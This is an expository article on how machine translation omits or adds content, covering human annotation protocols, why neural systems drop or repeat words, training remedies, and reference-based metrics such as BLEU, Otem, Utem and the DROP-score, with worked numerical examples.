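Different groups of annotators can mark very different numbers of errors. When Kocmi and colleagues had ten experienced MQM annotators redo part of the 2023 WMT evaluation, the new annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the original WMT annotators had marked 3.37. The team attributes the gap mainly to the difference between the two groups. Two studies could therefore report different omission rates because they used different annotators, even if the systems were equally good.

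### Marking errors without types

MQM takes time because annotators have to classify every error. Kocmi and colleagues designed Error Span Annotation (ESA) to avoid this step. Annotators highlight errors in the translation, mark each as minor or major, and then give the segment an overall score from 0 to 100. In the team's English–German experiment, the median time per segment was 38 seconds with MQM and 29 with ESA, and ESA ranked the systems about as well as MQM.

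ESA annotators mark an omission with a "missing" tag. They don't highlight anything in the source, because the designers wanted the protocol to work for translations of audio and video too. The tag lets researchers count omissions, but they can't count additions separately, because annotators mark an added phrase only as a minor or major error, as they would a wrong word or a grammar mistake. The tag also doesn't record what is missing, which in one of Kocmi and colleagues' examples is a speaker label, "(PERSON2)". Someone has to compare the texts again to separate trivial omissions from serious ones.

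Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that ESA doesn't give developers a breakdown of error types, which could help them improve their systems. They argue that ESA is meant for evaluation, not diagnosis, and that others can classify the marked errors later. But later classification covers only the errors the first annotators marked, so any additions they missed remain uncounted.

WMT's general translation task has since adopted ESA. According to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), professional translators used it to evaluate the 2024 systems, marking errors in nearly 50,000 translations only as minor or major. WMT used it again in 2025, when most participants relied on large language models. These annotations can be used to count how often annotators applied the "missing" tag, but not how often language models added content.

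The tag counts are also unreliable. In the 2025 data, which cover 14 language pairs, Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement between human annotators at an F1 of 0.20 for missing content and 0.45 for errors of any kind. Agreement on missing content may be lower partly because its tag is easy to forget when all other marks go on visible text. The languages and annotators differ from those in the 2023 MQM data, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show whether highlighting the source improves agreement.

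### Rates for language models

Two studies from 2026 looked at error types in newer translations, though neither drew its sample in a way that gives a general rate.

Thellmann and colleagues studied DeepL's machine translations of English test questions that researchers use to compare language models. For each of nine languages, they drew 25 segments at random, with a fixed quota from each of five question collections, and excluded very short segments. One professional per language marked the errors and found about six per segment on average. The error types included omission and addition.

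The team did not publish counts by error type, so the study gives no omission rate. It had one annotator per language, so it can't measure agreement between people. After allowing for whether a language model could solve the English question, the model was 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer the translated one correctly if language models used as annotators had marked an error of any type in the translation. In one Slovenian question, two answer options that differed in English had become identical.

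In May 2026, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso had four language models translate 1,700 passages from the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism, into English (*From Outliers to Errors*, 2026). They used a program to measure how much each of the 6,800 translations differed in meaning from three published human translations. A panel of three other language models then compared only the 1,203 that differed most with the Pali and the human versions. By majority vote, the panel judged 865 to be acceptable variations and found minor errors in 169 and major errors in another 169.

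The most common major error was omission or truncation, with 52 cases. There were 35 mistakes in doctrinal terms and 20 additions or hallucinations. Grok 4.3 produced 48 of the 52 omissions, about one for every 35 passages it translated. The other four came from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, across a combined 5,100 translations. The omissions may also depend on the settings, since the team sent passages in batches, without the surrounding text, and asked for reasoning to be switched off or kept to a minimum.

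The way the translations were chosen favours large omissions. A translation missing half a passage will usually be far from the human versions, but one missing a short phrase can be close to them and never reach the panel. This may be why 52 of the 62 omissions found were major, a far higher share than in the 2020 news translations. The team separately counted 11 major and 60 minor cases where a translation failed to fill in formulas that the Pali text abbreviates. Some of these would be omissions under a broader definition.

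One of the three researchers, who has formal training in Pali, checked the method by judging 300 translations by hand. Of the 200 below the cut-off for the panel, three had major errors. If that rate held for all 5,597 unjudged translations, they would contain about 84 more major errors, half as many again as the panel found. In the full sample, the panel found 10 of the 15 major errors and raised five false alarms.

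Language models also have particular trouble with omissions. Almaghout and colleagues tested four as annotators. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human annotators, with an F1 of 0.30 on omissions, and the others scored between 0.06 and 0.15. The Pali panel used other models and could also consult human translations, so it may have done better.

### Why readers overlook omissions

Most readers of a translation never see the source, so fluent wording can hide an omission. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency over Adequacy*, showed people good translations mixed with faulty ones and asked about their trust in the system. People reacted strongly to translations that read badly but were much less concerned about fluent ones that got the meaning wrong.

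Annotators who have the source still miss errors. Kocmi and colleagues tested their annotators' attention by replacing part of some translations with random words, as in "the meeting squirrels tense". Annotators highlighted the random words in only 56% of cases with ESA and 76% with MQM. With ESA they sometimes lowered the score without marking the error, so 56% understates how often they noticed the errors. Annotators probably miss omissions more often because they are less conspicuous than random words, but the experiment did not test this.

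Annotators mark many more errors when they are prompted with possible ones. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2025), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, showed annotators errors that a program had already marked. Almaghout and colleagues report that these annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 for those working without help. Some of the extra marks may be false alarms that annotators accepted from the program. Prompting also helped expose the missing "at present" in Vamvas and Sennrich's data, since the rater who confirmed the omission had been shown the suspicious words.

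Evidence that annotators overlook omissions more often than other errors is weaker. In the 2023 MQM data, annotators agreed on omissions (0.36) almost as much as on mistranslations (0.37). If trained annotators missed omissions much more often, they should have agreed on them less, unless the omissions they did mark were mostly obvious.

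## Why neural systems drop and repeat content

Neural systems keep no list of the source words they have translated. The scores that rank their candidate translations favour short ones, and some of the human translations they learn from are incomplete. Researchers have tested remedies for all three problems, but the remedies did not all reduce the same errors.

### No record of translated words

Phrase-based systems covered the whole source by keeping a list with one entry per source word and changing each entry from 0 to 1 once they had translated that word. After the second and third words of a four-word source, for example, the list was 0, 1, 1, 0, and the translation ended when every entry was 1. The neural systems of the mid-2010s used attention instead. Before writing each word, such a network gives every source word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the next word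 using a mixture of the source words in those proportions. While it writes "Flugzeug", for example, most of the weight should be on "plane".

In 2016, Tu and colleagues argued that this design makes omissions and repetitions inevitable. The weight on a source word depends on that word and the network's current state, but not directly on earlier weights. The network can therefore return to a word it has already translated, or finish without using another. In one of their Chinese–English examples, a system translated the word for "close" twice and left out the word for "were forced to".

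Their remedy adds a running total, called coverage, for each source word. Let w(i, j) be the weight on source word j while the network writes word i of the translation. Let F(j) be the fertility of source word j, meaning the number of translation words it should produce, which the network estimates from the source. Coverage starts at 0 and grows at each step:

C(i, j) = C(i − 1, j) + w(i, j) / F(j)

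The network uses C(i − 1, j) as an extra input when it computes the weights for word i. Suppose it has written "Bitte verlassen Sie das Flugzeug" and put a weight of 0.02 on "landing" at each of the five steps. If the fertility of "landing" is 1, its coverage is 0.1, and the network can learn to shift attention to words with low coverage. Unlike the old list of zeros and ones, which was a strict rule, coverage only influences the weights, so the network can still stop here without translating "landing". In a second version, the coverage of each source word is a vector of up to ten numbers, which a small neural network updates.

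Two evaluators compared the second version with the original system on 200 Chinese sentences, without knowing which system had produced which translation. The second version left 16.7% of source words untranslated, compared with 25.0% for the original, and translated 2.7% too often, compared with 4.5%. Many of the original system's omissions were whole clauses in long sentences. In a sentence about a basketball player's injury, it left out the clause saying that his team had won four games and lost eight in the meantime. The second version translated the clause, but wrongly, as "with a team in the period of 4 to 8".

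In *Otem&Utem*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) later compared translations with references and found that the coverage vector clearly reduced repetition but hardly changed the amount of missing content.

Attention is an unreliable record of what the network has translated. Tu and colleagues also tried training the network to make each source word's total weight match its fertility, and translation quality consistently fell. They point out that the network's representation of a word includes information about the words around it, so the weight on a word does not show how much of it the translation conveys. Ferreira and Martins, in *Improving the Quality of Neural Machine Translation*, instead set an upper limit on the attention each source word can receive. *Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that this generally reduced repetition and dropped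 words in tests on small datasets.

### Why the most probable translation is often too short

Instead of multiplying the probabilities of a translation's words, programs usually add their logarithms, which gives the same ranking:

log p(Y | X) = log p(y₁ | X) + log p(y₂ | X, y₁) + …

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so every extra word lowers the total. Suppose that after "Bitte verlassen Sie das Flugzeug" the network gives the full stop a probability of 0.3 and "nach" 0.4. The remaining 0.3 goes to other ways of mentioning the landing, such as a clause starting with "sobald" ("as soon as"). If "der", "Landung" and the final full stop have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the ending "nach der Landung." has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.27. Although the network gives a 70% probability to mentioning the landing, that probability is split among several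 wordings, so the incomplete sentence is the most probable translation.

A program that always picks the most likely next word would still produce the complete translation, so missing the most probable translation can be an advantage. Many neural systems use beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step, so it can also miss the most probable translation.

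In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) describe a search program that always finds the translation the model scores highest. Because extra words can only lower the score, the program can abandon any partial translation that scores below the best complete one found so far. They tested it on 2,169 English sentences with an English–German Transformer, the type of network behind most current systems. The table gives the results, including BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences the translations share with the reference translations.

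| Search method | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations | Length relative to reference | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely next word | 73.6% | 0% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 57.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, including nearly all of those longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better Transformer, it was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

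Ruling out empty translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were only 30% to 50% as long. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) describes a search for the most probable translation of each length. The shortest were not complete sentences, but above a certain length they were grammatical and became more detailed as the length increased. The most probable translation of a given length can therefore be fluent but leave out a detail.

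*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) gives an example with typical scores. For a German–English system, the log-probability of an empty translation was −8.94, or about 1 in 7,600. A 20-word translation with an average log-probability of −0.40 per word scores −8.0, which is higher than the empty translation's score. With the same average, a 23-word translation would score −9.2, which is lower, and this helps explain why systems do worse on long sentences. Label smoothing, a common training technique that makes the network reserve a little probability for every word in its vocabulary, lowers the scores of full-length translations. It increased the share of empty translations in all four translation directions tested.

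An empty translation with a probability of 1 in 7,600 can be the most probable one only if every other translation is even less likely. A program that picks words at random according to their probabilities would almost never produce it, so empty outputs are mainly a risk for programs that search for the most probable translation.

### Length normalisation and the coverage penalty

Developers usually correct for length when they rank the candidates. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) gives the formula that Google used:

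s(Y, X) = log p(Y | X) / lp(Y) + cp(X, Y)

lp(Y) = (5 + |Y|)^α / (5 + 1)^α

cp(X, Y) = β × Σⱼ log( min( Σᵢ w(i, j), 1 ) )

Here |Y| is the length of the translation, and α and β set the strength of the two corrections. Google usually set both to 0.2. The first correction, length normalisation, divides the log-probability, which is negative, by a number that grows with length, and this raises the scores of longer translations. The second, the coverage penalty, lowers the score for each source word whose total attention is below 1.

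In the German example, suppose the first five words contribute −1.0 to the log-probability of each sentence. The total is then −2.20 for the incomplete sentence and −2.30 for the complete one. Counting the full stop, the incomplete sentence has six tokens and the complete one has nine. Length normalisation changes their scores to −1.95 and −1.94, which puts the complete sentence slightly ahead. If "after" and "landing" each received a total attention of 0.1 in the incomplete sentence, the coverage penalty lowers its score by another 0.92. Attention above 1 does not change the score, so the penalty discourages omissions but not repetitions.

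On Google's English–French development data, length normalisation and a coverage penalty together raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4. The coverage penalty alone achieved the same gain, while length normalisation alone reached 31.2 at most. With α and β both set to 1, BLEU fell to 27.2. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) reports that a coverage penalty brought no further gain when the length correction was strong enough, so the two probably have largely the same effect. After Google also trained its network to maximise a score similar to BLEU, the corrections added only 0.2 points. These figures do not show how many omissions the corrections prevented, because BLEU does not count omissions separately.

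A translation of the right length can still have the wrong content. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated their exact search with a simpler correction that divides the score by the number of words. On the 48% of sentences tested, the translations were now about as long as the references, but their BLEU was 36.4, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search without the correction. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) argues that the fault is in the network, not the search. At each step, the network divides a total probability of 1 among the possible next words, and ordinary training never compares a whole translation with a shorter one.

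### Incomplete training pairs

A network learns to translate from pairs of source texts and human translations. Training raises the probability of each human translation, whether or not it is complete. If the translations often leave out phrases, the network learns to sometimes stop early.

Many of these pairs come from websites, where a program has matched sentences that seem to be translations of each other. *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (2024) found faults in 77% of the pairs checked in the raw version of ParaCrawl, a large web collection. In half of the faulty pairs, the sentences did not match in meaning. Two other collections were more than 50% faulty even after filtering. *Beyond Noise* (2021) describes a less obvious fault, in which two Wikipedia sentences share their main content but differ in some details. Each unmatched detail gives the network an example of omission or addition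 during training.

Human translators also leave things out. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (Wu, Nagata and colleagues, 2024) gives a Chinese example whose subject is "Fuller", but the human translation, "After the failure of the attempted coup," omits the name. The translator may have moved it to a later part of the sentence, but the network has only this pair to learn from.

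*On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018) tested several faults by adding each one separately to clean German–English data. Pairs in which the "translation" was a copy of the source taught systems to copy their input. The evidence for omissions is less direct. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on translations that covered most of the source and another on translations that covered less of it. The first had clearly higher BLEU scores, but they did not count omissions in this comparison. Faulty pairs might also strengthen the bias towards short output, because contradictory examples spread the probability over more words, which lowers the scores of long translations.

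### Training against omissions

Developers can reduce omissions by adding a comparison between complete and shortened translations to training. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Word Omission Errors in Neural Machine Translation*, deleted words from references and trained the network to give the full reference a higher probility than the shortened copy. They varied the number of deleted words, their frequency and their part of speech. RWS's *A Selection from ACL 2019* (2019) reports that a few hundred training steps were enough and that human evaluators found 1.6 to 3 times fewer omissions, depending on the task. General translation quality also improved for Chinese, German and Russian into English. The method addresses only omissions, because the shortened copies contain no examples of added content.

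Wu and colleagues applied a similar idea to ALMA-13B, a language model trained for translation. For each source text they collected a human translation and the output of two machine translation tools. A word alignment program measured the share of source words with a counterpart in each translation. They then trained ALMA with direct preference optimisation to raise the probability of the translation with the highest share relative to the one with the lowest.

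To test the result, they took the 100 Chinese–English segments on which the original ALMA had the lowest COMET scores. Three volunteers judged 56% of the original translations and 80% of the new ones to be free of omissions. The share without hallucination rose from 64% to 76%. But they had chosen segments on which the original model did badly, so almost any change to the model would probably have brought some improvement. COMET rose from 49.9 to 59.0 on the 100 segments and fell from 81.4 to 81.2 on the rest.

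The method also lowered general quality in some directions, as measured by COMET. COMET fell in all five directions out of English, most for English–Icelandic, from 85.9 to 84.4, and rose slightly in all five into English. Average BLEU across all ten directions rose by about 0.1 points. Some of the new translations covered more words but were still wrong. In one example, the new model mentioned the pictures and the box, which the original model had left out, but it put the frame in the box, where the source had the pictures.

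Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *M2PO*, tried to avoid this trade-off by ranking translations by general quality as well as completeness. They generated eight translations of each of about 20,000 source texts and scored them with a quality estimation model. They multiplied each score by a factor between 1.0 and 0.1, depending on how fully a language model judged the translation to match the source. Translations with small omissions usually ranked in the middle, so the team paired not only the best translation with the worst, but also the second-best with the second-worst, and so on.

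For a model with nine billion parameters, the average share of source content preserved in the translations rose from 96.1% to 97.9%, and the xCOMET score rose from 87.2 to 89.7. Training the same model with the quality estimation score alone gave 97.1% and 88.6. The trade-off that Wu and colleagues found is avoidable, at least by these measures. However, a language model estimated the share of preserved content, much as one had judged completeness for the ranking, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce translations that such a judge scores highly.

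Another approach leaves the network unchanged and checks its output. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a system that translates long texts in chunks and can retry a chunk, or switch to a fallback, when a check flags a possible omission. The evaluation tested how the system responds to these flags but did not measure how accurate they are on real translations.

### Omissions with a high probability

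A detector that flags translations with low total probability would miss many omissions. In the German example, the incomplete sentence is the most probable translation, so the detector would be more likely to flag the complete one. The average log-probability per word works better here because it is higher for the complete sentence (−0.26) than for the incomplete one (−0.37). Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real translations, where the average rose steadily with the share of source content preserved.

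The average can still fail when the network has learned the omission from its training pairs. If many German translations of airline announcements leave out "after landing", the network may give the full stop after "Flugzeug" a probability of 0.9. The incomplete sentence then has an average of −0.18, which is better than the complete sentence's earlier average, and the omission can't be detected from the network's probabilities.

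## Comparing the translation with a reference

A human translation of the same source can reveal an omission that doesn't show in the network's probabilities. If the reference mentions the landing and the system's translation doesn't, the system has probably left something out. Several scores use this comparison, and most match words only by their form.

### How BLEU handles both errors

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002, and for many years it was the most widely used automatic metric. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Let t(g) be the number of times an n-gram g occurs in the translation, and r(g) the number of times it occurs in the reference. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes a precision, with both sums running over the different n-grams in the translation:

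pₙ = Σ min(t(g), r(g)) / Σ t(g)

Taking the minimum, known as clipping, counts a word at most as many times as it appears in the reference. If the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and the translation is "the" repeated seven times, only two of the seven count. Without clipping, the translation would have perfect single-word precision. With several references, the limit for each word is its highest count in any one of them.

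Repeated words lower the precision because of clipping, and added words lower it because they match nothing. Missing words need not lower it at all, since a translation that stops early can consist entirely of n-grams from the reference. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, which depends on the number of words in the translation, |T|, and in the reference, |R|:

BP = 1 if |T| > |R|, otherwise e^(1 − |R|/|T|)

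BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. The three faulty German translations illustrate both safeguards. The reference is the complete sentence, which has eight words without punctuation. Translation A, which lacks "nach der Landung", has perfect precision but only five words, so its BLEU is e^(1 − 8/5), or 54.9. Translation B, which adds "durch die hintere Tür", has precisions of 8/12, 7/11, 6/10 and 5/9 and scores 61.3. Translation C, which contains "das Flugzeug" twice, has precisions of 8/10, 7/9, 6/8 and 4/7 and scores 71.9.

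Each error lowers the score, but a score of 61.3 doesn't show which error lowered it. The brevity penalty can also fail when researchers compute BLEU for a whole test set, because it then compares total lengths. If a system drops the last three words of one sentence and adds three words to another, the totals balance and the omission incurs no brevity penalty.

Yang and colleagues, who proposed the Otem and Utem scores in 2018, give a Chinese example about the United States and peace in the Middle East. One English translation has "a clear view on peace in the middle east peace", which repeats "peace". The other has "a clear view on in the middle east", which omits it. Against four references, the two translations get almost the same BLEU score, 45.83 for the first and 46.33 for the second.

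### Otem and Utem

Otem measures over-translation and Utem under-translation. Both keep BLEU's structure but replace the share of matching n-grams with a share of mismatched ones, so lower scores are better. For Otem, the surplus of an n-gram is:

over(g) = t(g) − r(g) if t(g) > r(g) > 0

over(g) = t(g) − 1 if t(g) > 1 and r(g) = 0

over(g) = 0 otherwise

For Utem, the shortfall is:

under(g) = r(g) − t(g) if r(g) > t(g), otherwise 0

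Dividing the surpluses by the number of n-grams in the translation, and the shortfalls by the number in the reference, gives two shares for each n:

oₙ = Σ over(g) / Σ t(g)

uₙ = Σ under(g) / Σ r(g)

Each score is the geometric mean of its shares, multiplied by a length factor:

Otem = Lₒ × (o₁ × … × o_N)^(1/N), where Lₒ = 1 if |T| < |R|, otherwise e^(1 − |R|/|T|)

Utem = Lᵤ × (u₁ × … × u_N)^(1/N), where Lᵤ = 1 if |T| > |R|, otherwise e^(1 − |T|/|R|)

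The length factors are never below 1. Repetition lengthens a translation, which increases the denominator of oₙ and makes the share too small. Lₒ compensates by raising the score of long translations, and Lᵤ raises the score of short ones. Yang and colleagues use N = 2 for Otem, because longer sequences rarely repeat, and N = 4 for Utem.

In translation C, "das" and "Flugzeug" each occur once too often among ten words, so o₁ is 2/10. The 2-gram "das Flugzeug" also occurs once too often, among nine 2-grams, so o₂ is 1/9. The geometric mean is 0.149 and the length factor is e^(1 − 8/10), or 1.22, so Otem is 0.182, or 18.2 on the usual scale. Translation A lacks three of the reference's n-grams at every length, so the shares are 3/8, 3/7, 3/6 and 3/5. Their geometric mean is 0.469 and the length factor is 1.455, so Utem is 68.2.

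Translation B scores zero on both. It contains the whole reference, so nothing is missing. Otem does not count the added phrase "durch die hintere Tür" as surplus because it measures only repetition, and each word of the phrase occurs only once.

The geometric mean also makes the scores unreliable for single sentences. If one share is zero, so is the whole score. In the sentence with two mentions of peace, the word repeats but no 2-gram does, so its Otem with N = 2 is zero. The scores work only when researchers pool the counts of many sentences.

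When there are several references, Yang and colleagues take r(g) for Otem from the reference in which the n-gram is rarest. In their own example, this counts correct words as errors. The sentence with two mentions of peace contains "the" three times. One reference has "the" four times, but another doesn't use it at all, so Otem counts two of the three as surplus. Taking the highest count, as BLEU does, would avoid this.

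### The test against human ratings

Yang and colleagues drew five groups of 50 Chinese sentences from a 2002 test set and collected translations from neural systems. Two annotators rated each translation for over-translation and under-translation on a scale from 1 (almost none) to 5 (a serious problem), and the team averaged their ratings. The annotators took sentence length into account, so five extra words might get a 2 in a 60-word sentence and a 4 in a ten-word one. The paper reports a total of 1,250 sentence pairs, but 250 sentences translated by the four systems it names would make 1,000.

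The Pearson correlation with the human ratings was 0.95 for Otem and 0.82 for Utem. BLEU's correlations were −0.19 for over-translation and −0.92 for under-translation, and they are expected to be negative because a higher BLEU score means a better translation. These figures support Otem, since BLEU was nearly unrelated to over-translation. They don't show that Utem is needed, because BLEU tracked under-translation more closely than Utem did.

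The paper calls Utem's correlation of 0.82 statistically significant and BLEU's −0.92 not significant. These statements can't both be true if the correlations come from the same number of points, because the significance of a Pearson correlation then depends only on its absolute value. The paper describes averaging the ratings for each system, which would give four points. The standard two-sided test then gives p-values of 0.054 for Otem, 0.18 for Utem and 0.08 for BLEU's correlation with under-translation, all above the usual limit of 0.05. With 20 points, one for each system in each group, all three would be significant.

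Ferreira and Martins later used these ratings to test two scores of their own on 888 translations from four systems. They state that there were too few points to assess significance.

Yang and colleagues also compared six Chinese–English systems. The table averages their results over the test sets from 2002, 2003 and 2004.

| System | BLEU | Otem | Utem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based statistical | 34.4 | 0.87 | 54.6 |
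| Hierarchical statistical | 35.9 | 0.66 | 53.9 |
| Neural with attention | 36.8 | 1.84 | 56.7 |
| The same with a coverage vector | 37.5 | 1.25 | 56.3 |
| Convolutional neural | 41.6 | 1.65 | 54.7 |
| Transformer | 41.6 | 0.85 | 54.2 |

The convolutional system and the Transformer have the same BLEU, but the convolutional system's Otem is almost twice as high. The two statistical systems have the lowest BLEU but repeat very little, as one would expect from systems that keep track of which source words they have translated.

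The systems' Utem scores are close, ranging from 54 to 57. Taken literally, these scores would mean that more than half of the reference's n-grams were missing from every system's output. No system left out close to half of the content, so most of the score must come from differences in wording.

### Counting missing and extra words

An older method counts the words directly. Popović and Ney (2011), in *Towards Automatic Error Analysis of Machine Translation Output*, start from the smallest number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn one text into the other. They give this example:

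- Reference: "Mister Commissioner, twenty-four hours sometimes can be too much time."
- Translation: "Mrs Commissioner, sometimes twenty-four hours is too much time."

A reference word counts as missing if it has no partner in this comparison, doesn't occur elsewhere in the translation, and doesn't share its dictionary form with any unmatched word there. "Can" is therefore missing, but "be" is an inflection error because the translation has "is", another form of the same verb. The same rule identifies extra words, with the translation and reference swapped. "Sometimes" is in a different place in the translation, but it isn't extra because the reference has it too. The program classes "Mrs" in place of "Mister" as a wrong word.

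This rule counts the four words of "durch die hintere Tür" as extra, so unlike Otem it can detect additions. But its count of extra words was its least reliable result. Popović and Ney ranked six versions of a Spanish–English system by the number of errors people found, and again by the number the program found. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.87 for missing words and −0.19 for extra words. For three German–English systems it was 0.6 and 0.5, though three systems are too few for a firm conclusion. They advise against using the extra-word count to compare systems.

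People also struggle to tell extra words from wrong ones. If the reference has "yesterday" and the translation has "the day before yesterday", an annotator could mark three extra words or one mistranslated expression.

The program's counts agreed better with human counts when people judged more strictly. When annotators compared a Chinese–English translation word by word with the reference, they found 288 missing words and 95 extra ones, and the program found 244 and 117. For European Parliament texts, other annotators used the reference only as a guide to the meaning. They found between 38 and 72 missing words in each of six translations, while the program found between 111 and 206, about three times as many. Most of the difference probably came from correct translations that were worded differently from the reference.

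### Scores for repetition and dropped words

*Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation* introduced two scores to go with its limits on attention. The REP-score starts with a count for each sentence:

σ = Σ max(0, t(g) − r(g)) + 2 × Σ max(0, t(ww) − r(ww))

The first sum runs over 2-grams g that occur at least twice in the translation. The second runs over single words w, where ww stands for the same word twice in a row. The score is the total of σ over all sentences, divided by the number of words in the references and multiplied by 100. Translation C has one surplus 2-gram and its reference has eight words, so its score is 12.5. With "Flugzeug Flugzeug" in place of "das Flugzeug das Flugzeug", it would be 25, because immediate repetitions count double. A single word repeated later in the sentence, like the second "peace", doesn't count. *Neural Text Generation with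 Artificial Negative Examples* (2020) extended the score to sequences of up to four words, but the extended score still doesn't count these repetitions.

The DROP-score uses word alignment. A program links the source to the reference and, separately, to the translation. Let S_ref be the set of source words with a link to the reference and S_trans the set with a link to the translation. As Ferreira and Martins write it, before a correction for length, the score for a sentence is:

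DROP = 100 × |S_ref \ S_trans| / |S_ref|

Here S_ref \ S_trans contains the source words that the reference covers and the translation doesn't. In translation A, these are "after" and "landing", two of six, so the score is 33.3.

Kong, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation with Adequacy-Oriented Learning*, use the same fraction but subtract it from 1, so that higher is better:

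CDR = 1 − |S_ref \ S_trans| / |S_ref|

CDR stands for coverage difference ratio. In the paper's example, the source is a Chinese sentence about firefighters rescuing a driver trapped in his car, and the system left out the rescue. The reference covers seven source words and the translation misses three of them, so CDR is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. The denominator includes only words that the reference covers, because some source words need no counterpart in the other language.

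The DROP-score gets its links from a separate alignment program, while CDR gets them from the attention weights of the translation network, linking each translated word to the source word with the highest weight. CDR is therefore only as reliable as those weights.

Kong and colleagues designed CDR as a training signal. On Chinese–English, training their network to raise CDR increased its BLEU from 36.8 to 38.0, while training it to raise BLEU increased it to 37.4. *Dynamic Past and Future for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) later reported a CDR of 0.79 for a new system and 0.73 for an ordinary Transformer. Three evaluators who read 100 sentences also found less under-translation in the new system's output, so in that case the CDR scores ranked the two systems in the same order as the evaluators did.

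Separate scores for repetition and dropped words can show effects that an overall score hides. In *Sparse and Constrained Attention*'s tests, adding the coverage penalty to an ordinary network slightly lowered the DROP-score and slightly raised the REP-score for all three language pairs. For German–English, the DROP-score fell from 5.89 to 5.74 and the REP-score rose from 3.37 to 3.47. These changes are expected, since the penalty discourages only omissions. BLEU rose for every pair, so it did not reveal the extra repetition.

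Yang and colleagues criticised the original forms of both scores for ignoring length. Ferreira and Martins added a penalty for short translations to the REP-score, because a system that writes very little has few chances to repeat itself. They also added a penalty for long translations to the DROP-score, because extra words give the alignment program more chances to find a link. The revised scores had Pearson correlations of −0.93 and −0.88 with the human ratings. These correlations should be positive, because higher scores mean more errors, as do higher ratings on the scale that Yang and colleagues describe. The scale may have been reversed in the data that Ferreira and Martins received.

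The next table applies all the scores to the three German translations, assuming perfect alignments.

| Score | A: "after landing" missing | B: "through the rear door" added | C: "the plane" twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (higher is better) | 54.9 | 61.3 | 71.9 |
| Otem | 0 | 0 | 18.2 |
| Utem | 68.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing words | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra words | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| REP-score | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
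| DROP-score | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| CDR (higher is better) | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

Translation B gets a perfect result on every score except BLEU and the count of extra words. BLEU doesn't identify the error, and the count of extra words was unreliable for comparing systems.

### Paraphrases

Each of these scores treats the reference as the standard, but a source sentence usually has many correct translations. If the reference were reworded as "Verlassen Sie die Maschine bitte nach der Landung", the complete German translation would seem to omit "die Maschine" and add "das Flugzeug". Its Utem would be 58.7, not far below the 68.2 that translation A received for a real omission.

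Popović and Ney found the same problem in real output. In one reference, the search for a missing man "was called off". A system's translation, "was abandoned", was also correct, but the program reported "called off" as missing. Popović and Ney suggest adding a list of synonyms, which would help with single words but not with a sentence that expresses the same idea in a different structure.

In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) found that every metric they tested agreed better with human judgments when they used more references per segment, up to seven, and took the average or highest score. References from translation companies of differing quality could be mixed, but each additional reference costs money.

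The style of the reference also matters. Many human translations follow the source closely in word order and phrasing. According to *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), such references favour systems that translate equally literally and penalise more natural output. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) suggests that learned metrics may be less affected. As a remedy, the 2020 study had people reword references as much as possible, though it notes that some rewording might reduce adequacy. Rewording could also make a count of missing words less reliable, since a freely worded reference shares fewer words with any translation.

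The DROP-score and CDR are less sensitive to paraphrase, because they compare which source words the two translations cover. "Flugzeug" and "Maschine" both link to "plane", so neither score changes when one replaces the other. However, an alignment program may fail to link some source words to a very free reference. Those words then drop out of S_ref, and the score doesn't count them if the machine translation omits them.

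### Errors in the reference

The reference may itself omit or add content. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from FLORES-200, a widely used multilingual test collection. The Chinese sentence says that Martelly has been selected for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council (CEP) for the fifth time in four years. The English reference, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", leaves out Haiti and the council's full name. GPT-4's translation includes both.

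FLORES-200 consists of English sentences that translators rendered into other languages, so this "reference" is the original and the Chinese translator probably added the explanation. Either way, when GPT-4 translates from Chinese and correctly writes "Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council", a comparison with the reference counts those words as additions.

The opposite error is harder to detect. Xu and colleagues' own model, ALMA, gave the council's name but left out Haiti. Since the reference doesn't mention Haiti either, no score in the table would count this as an omission. The DROP-score and CDR also miss such omissions, because they check only source words that the reference covers.

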